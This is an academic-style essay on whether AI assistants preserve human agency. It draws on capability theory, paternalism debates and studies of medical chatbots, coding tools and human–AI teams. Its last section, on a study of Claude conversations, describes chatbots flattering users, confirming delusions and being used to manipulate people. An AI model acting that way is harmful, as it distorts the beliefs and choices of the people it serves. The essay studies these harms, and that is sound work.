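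A person understands a result well enough if she can judge whether it served her aim, even if she cannot follow every step. Zhang and Varshney distinguish a system that nobody can inspect from one whose workings are open but do not correspond to any reason a person would recognise. For example, an artist who asks why an AI tool shaded a drawing in a certain way will not learn the reason from a list of the calculations behind it.

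Time, money, lost skill and punishment by other people can all make it harder to take a task back. A worker who may overrule a system but would lose her job for doing so does not meet the condition. Some tasks are impossible to take back once begun. A patient under anaesthetic cannot stop the operation, so she needs to know more beforehand, and the surgeon's authority should cover only what she agreed to. Wiener's fast machines raise the same problem, but the moment for consent is less clear.

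People sometimes choose to give up the power to take back a task. A gambler might have an assistant block betting sites for a month and ignore his requests to unblock them. He has less agency over his betting that month, but he chose this to protect what he really cares about. The arrangement seems acceptable because he made it himself and it ends soon. A permanent block would be harder to defend, since he could not correct it if his circumstances or values changed.

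The conditions do not cover where a person's aim came from. Elster's fox stops wanting grapes because he cannot reach them. He could send an assistant to find him dinner, understand everything it did and dismiss it whenever he liked, but it would not bring him grapes because he had told it that he did not want any.

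## Whether a good life requires agency

The assistant that declined a dinner invitation for its owner got one small decision right. Suppose an assistant got all the large ones right too. Marta is moving to a city she does not know. In one version, an AI assistant called the *steward* finds her a flat, a job and a doctor, signs everything in her name and tells her where to collect the keys. In the other, an AI assistant called the *adviser* shows her several of each, answers her questions and warns her about a damp wall, and she picks the same three that the steward would have picked. Her income, health and moods over the following years are the same in both versions.

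The two versions differ only in Marta's agency, so if she is worse off with the steward, agency must be part of a good life. Otherwise, agency may still be a useful means to a good life.

### Fasting and starving

Sen's capability approach gives a reason to think Marta has lost something. Robeyns and Byskov (2025) summarise the approach as claiming that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance, and that well-being consists of "functionings" and "capabilities". Functionings are what a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or travelling, and capabilities are the real freedoms to be or do such things.

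Sen compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. The two may be equally malnourished, but the person fasting has chosen not to eat, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains. Body weight alone would not show this difference. Sen therefore wants any evaluation of people's lives to count what they are free to do as well as what they achieve.

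The person fasting in the example has food available and has also decided not to eat, but someone can have alternatives without making a decision. Suppose the steward gives Marta a week to cancel any contract it signs, and she lets them all stand without reading them. Sen's approach gives little reason to object, since she could have cancelled them. Someone who still thinks she has lost something must value the act of choosing as well as the power to choose.

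Sen also separated a person's well-being, meaning how her own life is going, from her agency. He used "agency" more broadly than Prunkl does, to mean the pursuit of whatever goals a person has reason to value, including goals that don't benefit her. Marta might send a fifth of her salary to striking miners in her home town and so live in a smaller flat. A steward that looked after her well-being would stop the payments, while one that served her agency would keep making them.

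Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of the freedoms that matter, but Nussbaum proposed ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Practical reason, the ability to form an idea of the good and plan one's life by it, comes closest to human agency. Nussbaum holds that people are entitled to a minimum of each, so excellent health cannot make up for having no say in one's own plans. But they are entitled to the ability and may choose not to use it. For example, a nun who has promised obedience still has practical reason if she is free to leave.

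### A model of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a mathematical model of assistance on these ideas. A person has resources *x*, such as money, books or an AI system. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics *c*, such as her eyesight, and on the conditions of her society *s*, such as its roads and libraries. She also chooses a way *f* of using her resources. Together these produce a set of functionings *b*:

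*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

An older woman who wants to read, for example, needs a library within reach, the ability to see print and knowledge of the language. *Q* is the set of every *b* she could achieve by choosing different resources and ways of using them. The model is used to assess the options she has before she chooses among them.

London and Heidari give two conditions that any acceptable interaction must meet. The first is that it must leave the person with at least one option in *Q* that meets the minimum level for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. They reserve "real freedom" for options of this kind, which is a narrower use than Sen's idea requires. The condition is deliberately weak, so a person may give up some options in return for something else as long as she can still meet all ten minimums.

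Their second condition concerns what she herself wants from life. A function *v* scores each option separately for each of her goals. It does not add the scores, because some people think their goals have no common scale, or that trading one for another would be wrong. One option therefore beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of options that no other option beats.

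Suppose Marta's goals are her career and her family, and she has three job offers. Offer A scores 8 for career and 3 for family, offer B scores 5 and 7, and offer C scores 4 and 6. B beats C, but A and B do not beat each other, so *M* contains A and B. If *Q*′ is her set of options after the interaction, the second condition is:

for every *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ such that *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*)

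An AI system could therefore hide offer C from Marta. But it could not take away offer A without a replacement at least as good for both goals, even if she would have picked B.

Assistance must either improve a person's basic capabilities or match every option in *M* and improve on at least one, so avoiding harm is not enough. London and Heidari call anything less a weak benefit, such as a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone. An AI system that plans meals and shopping for a woman in early cognitive decline could meet the higher standard, because it might let her keep living independently.

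The steward leaves Marta only the option it has picked. If it accepts offer B, she loses A, and it has broken the second condition. But if one job had been better than all the others for both goals, *M* would have contained only that job, and the steward could have accepted it without breaking the condition. The formula therefore shows a loss only where Marta faced a real dilemma. London and Heidari could find a loss even when one job is best, by listing "choosing my own job" among her goals or by ruling that she had fallen below the minimum for practical reason. But they would then be assuming that choosing is valuable, so they could not use the model to argue for it.

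### Assistance and its failures

Assistance can go wrong when a person ends up with an option because it suits somebody else's values. One of London and Heidari's examples is a monitoring system that someone buys for an older relative. Suppose a son installs one for his mother because he cares most about her safety, while she cares more about her privacy. This is *unjustified paternalism*, because he is acting for her good but by his own idea of it. Threatening to stop helping her unless she accepts the system would be *coercion*, which makes her other options worse. Hiding how much it records would be *deception*, which controls what she knows.

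*Exploitation* has a different aim, which is material gain for the exploiter or a third party. A manufacturer would be exploiting the mother if it designed the device to collect recordings it could sell, regardless of the effect on her. *Domination* is the broadest of these wrongs. A person who dominates someone has enough power over her information or circumstances to get the choice he wants, regardless of her values. He need not want money. London and Heidari give the example of someone who controls what a social media platform shows to voters.

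One kind of exploitation fits the model badly. A desperate worker may accept an unfair offer freely and with full information, and the offer then adds to her options. London and Heidari reply that unfair treatment pushes her below the minimum for affiliation, because Nussbaum's account of affiliation includes being treated as an equal. Their reply correctly counts the case as exploitation, but it relies on a standard of fairness from outside the model.

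They do allow some paternalism. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a woman deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train when she wants to go uptown, and her friend drags her off it. He is justified because he knows what she would choose, she is unaware of a fact that would change her mind, he has no time to tell her, and being dragged off is less bad for her than the wrong journey would be. He would not be justified in stopping the whole train.

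The steward fails this test even when it chooses perfectly, because it had time to ask. London and Heidari claim that unjustified paternalism over anything significant violates at least one of their two conditions. But when one job is better than all the others, the steward can act paternalistically without violating either, unless choosing counts as a good in its own right.

The model also holds a person's values fixed and covers only a single moment. A steward that spent ten years teaching Marta to want only what it could supply would therefore pass, because she would no longer want anything else, just as Elster's fox does not miss the grapes because it has stopped wanting them.

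### Learning by choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three reasons for not simply following custom, and they apply equally well to following a steward. First, the experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misinterpreted it. Second, a custom may suit ordinary people in ordinary circumstances but not someone unusual. Third, even when a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom gives them no practice in judging, a faculty people use "only in making a choice". Later in the book, Mill added that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

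Technical progress threatens the argument from knowledge most. Mill was thinking of neighbours and officials, who know little about most of the people they would like to direct. An assistant that has read Marta's messages for ten years might predict better than she can whether she will like a flat. But it cannot look up a preference she does not have yet. She may decide only while comparing flats that she would accept a long commute for a garden, and if the assistant compares them for her, she may never form a view.

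The argument from practice applies even to a perfect steward, but it also makes the thought experiment harder to sustain, because the two versions of Marta's life are no longer the same. She can probably tell an honest landlord from a crook after ten years with the adviser, but probably not after ten years with the steward. If we assume that the steward never fails and she never needs the skill, Mill would have to argue that good judgement is worth having even if it goes unused. He seems to have believed this, since he called individuality one of the elements of well-being, and The Victorian Web takes his central objection to be that a man who follows custom blindly is to that extent less of a human person. Mill therefore valued choice both for its results and for its own sake.

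### Evidence from self-determination theory

Psychologists have tested a related claim. According to Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of belonging with others). People in every culture should do better if they satisfy these needs.

*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, totalling 12,906 people, and found a correlation of .46 between autonomy and well-being (95 per cent confidence interval .42 to .50). Differences in autonomy are therefore associated with about a fifth of the variation in well-being (.46 squared is .21). *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) reviewed 90 reports on schoolchildren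 and found a correlation of .37 between the two. Children who felt their autonomy was frustrated also reported more depression, stress and similar problems, with a correlation of .34.

These relationships are moderately strong, but they don't show that autonomy causes well-being. Cheerful people may feel freer, and money or kind parents may make people both freer and happier. All of Yu and colleagues' data came from self-reports, so a person in a good mood may have given high answers to both sets of questions. Correlations in individual samples ranged from .10 to .71. Vite and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make their averages too high.

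Some studies find no clear link between autonomy and well-being. In *Paths to Autonomous Motivation and Well-being*, a study of students in the health professions, competence and relatedness had significant direct associations with well-being, but autonomy did not. This is weak evidence against the theory because the estimate for autonomy (0.26) was nearly as large as the estimate for competence (0.29) and much less precise.

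A bigger problem for premise 2 is that the questionnaires measure whether people feel autonomous, which they might do without making their own decisions. Respondents report whether their choices reflect their true interests and values, and whether they feel free to decide how to live. Self-determination theorists define autonomy as endorsing what one does, and Vite and colleagues left out studies that measured only opportunities for choice. Marta might endorse everything the steward does and score as highly as she would with the adviser. The evidence suggests that people do badly when they feel controlled, but it does not show that they need to make their own decisions. To test that, researchers would have to assign people at random to a steward or an adviser and keep the results equal.

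### Differences between cultures

Some psychologists have argued that autonomy is a Western, individualistic value that matters less in East Asia. The two reviews give a mixed picture:

| Correlation | United States or Canada | East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and well-being, mostly young adults (Yu and colleagues; United States only) | .48 | .43 |
| Autonomy and well-being, schoolchildren (Vite and colleagues) | .27 | .45 |
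| Autonomy and ill-being, schoolchildren (Vite and colleagues) | −.40 | −.26 |

The difference Yu and colleagues found was not significant, but they had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a small one. Among schoolchildren, autonomy was more strongly linked to well-being in East Asia. Vite and colleagues suggest that autonomy may matter more where people have less of it. But the link with ill-being was stronger in North America, which this explanation would not predict.

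In both reviews, autonomy is associated with greater well-being in East Asia, so it is hard to argue that autonomy in the psychologists' sense matters only in the West. The critics have a stronger case if they mean independence. Vite and colleagues cite an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper in which choosing for oneself was more closely tied to motivation and performance among white Americans than among Asian Americans. In a family that makes important decisions together, Marta might ask her parents to choose her flat and feel that this was entirely her own wish. An account of agency that counted this as a loss would be culturally narrow. The account of delegation given earlier does not count it as a loss, provided that she sets the aim and can still refuse the flat.

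No correlation, in any country, can show that people *ought* to value choosing. If daughters in a culture are content to have no say, that is evidence about their contentment, but critics of such a culture have usually objected to something other than unhappiness.

### When people choose badly

Defenders of paternalism would challenge the assumption that Marta chooses as well as the steward does. People buy the damp flat because it has a nice view, and they put off joining a pension scheme for years. The philosopher Sarah Conly argued in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that governments should sometimes ban harmful options, including cigarettes, because people predictably choose in ways that defeat their own goals. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favour milder measures that leave every option open, such as automatically enrolling workers in a pension and letting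 them opt out.

This argument is serious because it judges people's choices by their own goals. London and Heidari use the same standard and distinguish a person's considered values from the passing desires that sometimes override them. But they think paternalism is rarely justified, because the person who steps in will often be wrong about what the other person values.

Their conditions are also too strict for some of the cases they want to allow. They approve of software that stops a drunk person from sending messages he will regret. But they also require that he be unaware of some relevant fact, and drunk people usually know whom they are writing to. The better justification is that he set up the software himself, as the gambler did with his block on betting sites. Conly's ban, by contrast, would apply to smokers who never agreed to it.

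Even if agency is part of a good life, Marta might gain more than she lost if a steward chose much better than she would. The case for the steward is weakest when an adviser could have prevented the same mistake by pointing out the damp wall. It is also weaker if Marta cannot check whose interests the steward serves, since the power to correct her bad choices also lets a company steer her towards its own flats.

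### What different theories of welfare imply

Premise 2 is too strong if it means that nobody can have a good life without agency. A two-year-old can have a very good life while other people make nearly all of her decisions. The premise is more plausible if it means that agency is one part of a good life for adults who are capable of it, or that it usually helps them live one.

Nussbaum's theory supports the premise outright, since practical reason is on her list. *Objective list* theories of welfare, which hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, also support it if their list includes autonomy. But the main argument for including autonomy is an intuition about cases like Marta's, so these theories offer little to persuade readers who feel that she has lost nothing.

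On *preference-satisfaction* theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so the answer depends on what Marta wants. If she wanted to choose her own flat, the steward frustrated that desire even though it found the right one. If she hates flat-hunting, she has lost nothing, and forcing her to use the adviser would make her life worse. Since many people want to run their own affairs, these theories support the premise as a rule of thumb. The rule is less reliable where people have been pressured into wanting less, unless the theory counts only the preferences they would have if well informed and free of that pressure.

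*Hedonists*, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, reject the claim that agency is part of a good life. Marta feels the same in both versions, so for them neither is better. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. But Marta has a real flat and a real job under the steward, so a person could refuse the machine and still be happy with the steward. Hedonists can also accept agency as a rule of thumb, because people often enjoy choosing and suffer when others choose badly for them, though this reason would weaken as stewards improved.

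Someone who rejects premise 2 may still object to the steward. If a stranger lets himself into Marta's flat while she is out, sits in her kitchen for an hour and leaves everything as he found it, she is no worse off, but he had no right to be there. The steward may have wronged her in the same way by signing a lease she never authorised. This objection concerns what others may do to her rather than how well her life goes, so it can hold even if the steward's actions benefited her.

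## Why capability does not guarantee benefit

Marta's steward never chose a bad flat or misunderstood what she wanted. Real AI systems make such mistakes, and even when their answers are correct, a person may not benefit. This bears on premise 3, that gains in technical capability do not by themselves preserve or extend human agency, because the benefit of a correct answer depends much on what people do with it.

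### From a test score to a better outcome

For a system with a high test score to improve someone's life, five things usually have to go right:

1. Somebody chooses an aim worth pursuing.
2. The user conveys what matters about the situation.
3. The system answers well.
4. The user recognises a good answer and uses it.
5. The gain reaches the people it should reach.

A benchmark measures whether an AI system answers questions well. The questions are usually clear, with the aim already chosen and every necessary fact included, and nobody has to act on the answers.

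Take an invented example. A health chatbot gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time when it has the key facts. Users convey those facts 60 per cent of the time, and they adopt the right advice 60 per cent of the time when they get it. The share of users who end up following the right advice is

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.342

or about 34 per cent. A flawless chatbot would raise this only to 36 per cent, but users who conveyed the key facts 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 51 per cent.

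The calculation is a little pessimistic, because a chatbot may guess correctly from half the facts, and a user may ignore it and do the right thing. But the chatbot's benefit is only the difference between 34 per cent and the share of these people who would have found the right course of action without it. If a third would have done so with a search engine, the chatbot has added almost nothing.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes a similar chain for whole economies, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability creates the possibility "but not the guarantee" of productivity. The paper is conceptual and tests none of these steps, so evidence for them has to come from studies of people using the systems.

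### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues published such a study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, after releasing a preprint in 2025. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, they wrote scenarios describing ten medical conditions and gave them to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to present the same scenarios in conversation. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios, while people using them identified it in fewer than 34.5 per cent. About 44 per cent of people using a chatbot chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home.

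*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that people who used a chatbot did no better than a control group without one. The control group used internet search engines, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. The article also reports that chatbot users often left out relevant information, and that some misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's suggestions.

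The users were not always to blame. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) describes a scenario involving a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can indicate meningitis or bleeding around the brain. When one participant told GPT-4o about all three symptoms, it suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. Another participant worded the problem slightly differently and got different advice. The model could evidently recognise the conditions from a clear description, but its answers depended on wording that a patient has no reason to think important.

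The volunteers were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain may describe it better or may be too ill to describe it well. The three models are also old by now. Even so, the study supports premise 3 fairly directly. Agency requires options that a person can use, and people with a model that could name nearly every condition were no better at working out what was wrong than people with a search engine.

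People with more training can get much more out of the same kind of tool. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students were randomised to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model got the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model were right and none of those without it. These results are compatible with Premise 3, which denies only that capability is enough by itself. Medical students already know which details of a case matter and can tell a plausible diagnosis from a silly one.

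### Whether better systems will ask better questions

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. More capable AI systems might likewise ask users for the information they need, without help from human-centred designers.

The main evidence for this comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot that discussed their symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers counted a version as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported receiving from a clinician. On average, the four versions that drew out more information were 27.6 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. The two that asked the standard questions taught in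 medical schools were accurate 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for the two that chose their own questions. This difference was not significant, which suggests that the chatbot could interview users adequately without a script.

This improves on a chatbot that relies on users to volunteer everything. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users understood or did afterwards. It could check accuracy only for the 1,228 of 13,917 users who had reported a clinician's diagnosis.

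A second trial from Google, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared two chatbots for people about to see a doctor. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had minimal instructions, while the other asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and helped draw up a list of questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 73.8 per cent of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent of those with the plain one. About 42 per cent of conversations ended early with either chatbot, so the extra structure did not seem to put people off.

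The two chatbots shared a model, so they would have scored the same on a test of medical knowledge. But they differed in how well they prepared patients to speak for themselves in the consultation, as premise 3 predicts. Tan and colleagues also asked doctors to rate the conversations. The doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own, so expert approval was a poor guide to whether a patient felt ready. Patients answered the follow-up survey two weeks later for only 95 conversations, too few to settle whether feeling ready led to a better appointment.

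These trials show that chatbots can ask good questions when instructed to, but they do not reliably do so otherwise. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four invented cases that each began with a vague or falsely reassuring message. One patient wrote that he was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. He later revealed that he had diabetes, had skipped his insulin and was breathing strangely, which can mean a life-threatening emergency. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12. Even with the instruction, the models did not always ask the right questions. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.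 The researchers ran each conversation once, so the results illustrate a problem but do not measure how common it is.

Larger tests point the same way. *CARE-Bench* (2026) evaluated 11 models and found that they often advised that a case was not urgent before they had enough information to judge. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Hua and colleagues, the product recommended care within a day or two for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-ran part of that work on newer models and argues that failure rates like these partly reflect the test's format. A system can look worse in a rigid test, or better in a tidy benchmark, than it would be in conversation.

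Within a few years, most chatbots may interview their users well by default. That would remove one of the largest losses in the chain and make premise 3 matter less in practice for medical advice, but the premise would still be true. In Tan and colleagues' trial, the model already had this ability, and whether patients benefited from it depended on instructions that someone had to write. Good questions also don't ensure that a patient acts on the answer, and a system that learns exactly what its user intends may still fail to protect her agency.

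### Sound advice with small effects

Trained professionals do not always act on good advice either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without a language model that commented on their notes and raised a red alert when it detected a serious problem. The officers treated 9,691 patients.

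An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. The officers followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in the rest. The panel considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. Still, the odds that notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high for officers who had the model as for those who did not, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

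The patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. A test score does not measure how many people have a problem that the system could solve, and here treatment failed so rarely that even perfect advice, perfectly followed, could have spared only about 2 patients in 100.

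In software, much of the gain from AI is lost between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of *commits* (bundles of changes to the code) by 40 per cent. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished versions they released by 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not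 increase.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Their estimates imply that an increase in AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, and here it was about 0.25. In a simplified version of their model that gives AI output *A* and human effort *H* equal weight, finished output *Y* is

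*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *H* stays at 1, doubling *A* from 1 to 2 raises finished output by 21 per cent. Raising *A* to 10 increases output by 26 per cent, which is the most that extra code can add. The equal weights are only illustrative, but they show how a large gain at one stage can produce a much smaller gain in finished output.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at non-AI tools, and found very small effects. They could not measure the quality of the software directly, and their data exclude software that companies write for internal use. It is also too early to know how many of the new apps will eventually find users.

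The gains from AI may also go mainly to people who were already doing well. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI had raised their output by 3.6 per cent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent, but that only the experienced ones became more productive. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whom the tools were supposed to help. A company that wants more software may be satisfied, but a beginner who hoped to catch up by using AI has fallen further behind.

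### When people make the results worse

If people are the bottleneck, a company may reasonably wonder whether it needs them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives this doubt some support. It combines 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), corrected for small samples.

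People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The results depended heavily on which was stronger. If people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same AI accuracy and the same screen layout for different tasks, shows the contrast:

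| Share of correct answers | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one cannot judge which of the AI's answers to reject.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly tested simple classifiers that predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95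 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and machine. It sets the combination against whichever of the two did better alone in each experiment, and an employer often cannot know beforehand which that will be. But this does not explain the result in a case like the hotel reviews, where the machine did far better than the person. Such cases will become more common as AI systems improve, and in them the evidence favours removing the person.

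### Aims and execution

A supporter of human agency can accept much of this by separating agency over how a task is done from agency over its aims. In the hotel-review experiment, the researchers had set the aim of spotting fakes, and the participants had a say only in how to do it. The results suggest that software should do the spotting, but they have no bearing on who should decide where a traveller stays. She loses nothing important if software filters the reviews unaided, and she can choose her hotel with better information. This fits the earlier account of delegation, because she still sets the aim.

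The separation also helps to show whose agency is at stake. When a doctor wrongly overrules software that reads scans, the doctor exercises agency but the patient's health suffers. The patient may have more power over her life if the software reads the scan alone and the doctor spends the time discussing treatment with her. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review offers some evidence for dividing work this way, as it found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, and dividing a task into subtasks is not the same as separating aims from execution.

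The reply works less well when people discover their aims while doing the task, as Marta might by comparing flats. It also assumes that aims can be clearly separated from execution, and often they can't. A system told to find "the best treatment" for a cancer patient may have to choose between one that offers an extra year of life and one that means fewer months of nausea. In choosing, it decides something about what the patient should want, even though the instruction seems to be only about execution. Sometimes doing the task is itself the aim. A daughter who writes a speech for her father's funeral may not want a better speech by someone else.

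People can also end up controlling aims in name only. A manager who tells an AI system to cut costs has set the aim, but the system may make many decisions that she would have made differently if she had seen them. She could ask to review them all, but her review would again limit how fast the work gets done.

The reply does not work against a system that is also better at choosing aims. Such a system might predict more accurately than the patient which treatment she would later be glad she had. Only someone who values agency for its own sake would then have a reason to let her decide. That view depends on premise 2, and experiments on accuracy can neither support nor refute it.

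### Benefits that need no agency

Some technologies help people who do nothing. An airbag protects a driver who has never thought about it, and a drug discovered by an AI system can cure a patient who never described her symptoms to the system or judged its answers. In these cases, better technical capability leads to a benefit much more directly than it does with a chatbot.

Such benefits can also extend agency even if nobody designed them to. A patient who recovers can go back to work, travel and look after her children. These cases are compatible with Premise 3, but they limit what the human-centred argument can claim. If a drug fails to help people, the reason will seldom be that they had too little control over the software that found it.

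Whether a capable system benefits people still depends on what it is used for and who receives the gains. An airbag tuned for a heavy adult may injure a small one. A system that searches for drugs will look for whatever its owners choose, which may be a tenth treatment for a common disease when a rare one has none. A patient also needs a doctor who knows about the drug and someone to pay for it. As an individual, she may have no agency over any of this. Other people do, and a more capable system does not necessarily change their decisions.

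## Effects on users' beliefs, values and decisions

Premise 4 concerns human agency, but testing for authenticity is also worthwhile because an AI system may distort the beliefs and values people act on.

Many influences on a person's beliefs are harmless. Suppose Marta asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother £5,000. It could *persuade* her not to by pointing out that he never repaid the last loan, a reason she can check and reject. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined *manipulation* in 2019 as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. A company would be manipulating Marta if it had the chatbot raise the loan late at night, when she worries most about money, to sell her a savings account. The chatbot would be using *flattery* if it praised whichever choice she already favoured. Marta would be showing *voluntary deference* if she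 asked the chatbot to decide and did as it said.

On this definition, flattery is not always manipulation, because a chatbot may flatter its users without anyone intending it to. Deferring to the chatbot can be a form of delegation that preserves Marta's agency, if she has told it what matters to her and can ignore its answer.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A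 chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

Under this definition, a person's circumstances alone do not make her situationally disempowered. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered, although he has lost most of what Prunkl calls agency. Losing a skill does not count unless the person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it or act on her values, so a sailor who has GPS but forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered. Deference counts only if it leads to one of the three distortions, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to follow someone else. Without these exclusions, almost any use of a machine would count as disempowerment. But they also mean that Marta's steward, which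 always chose what she would have chosen, does not count as disempowering her.

A conversation seldom reveals what the user's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness, and could disempower her whether or not he does. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe:

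| Potential for distortion of | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot supports a questionable belief | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life |

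A small Claude model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with people's, more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

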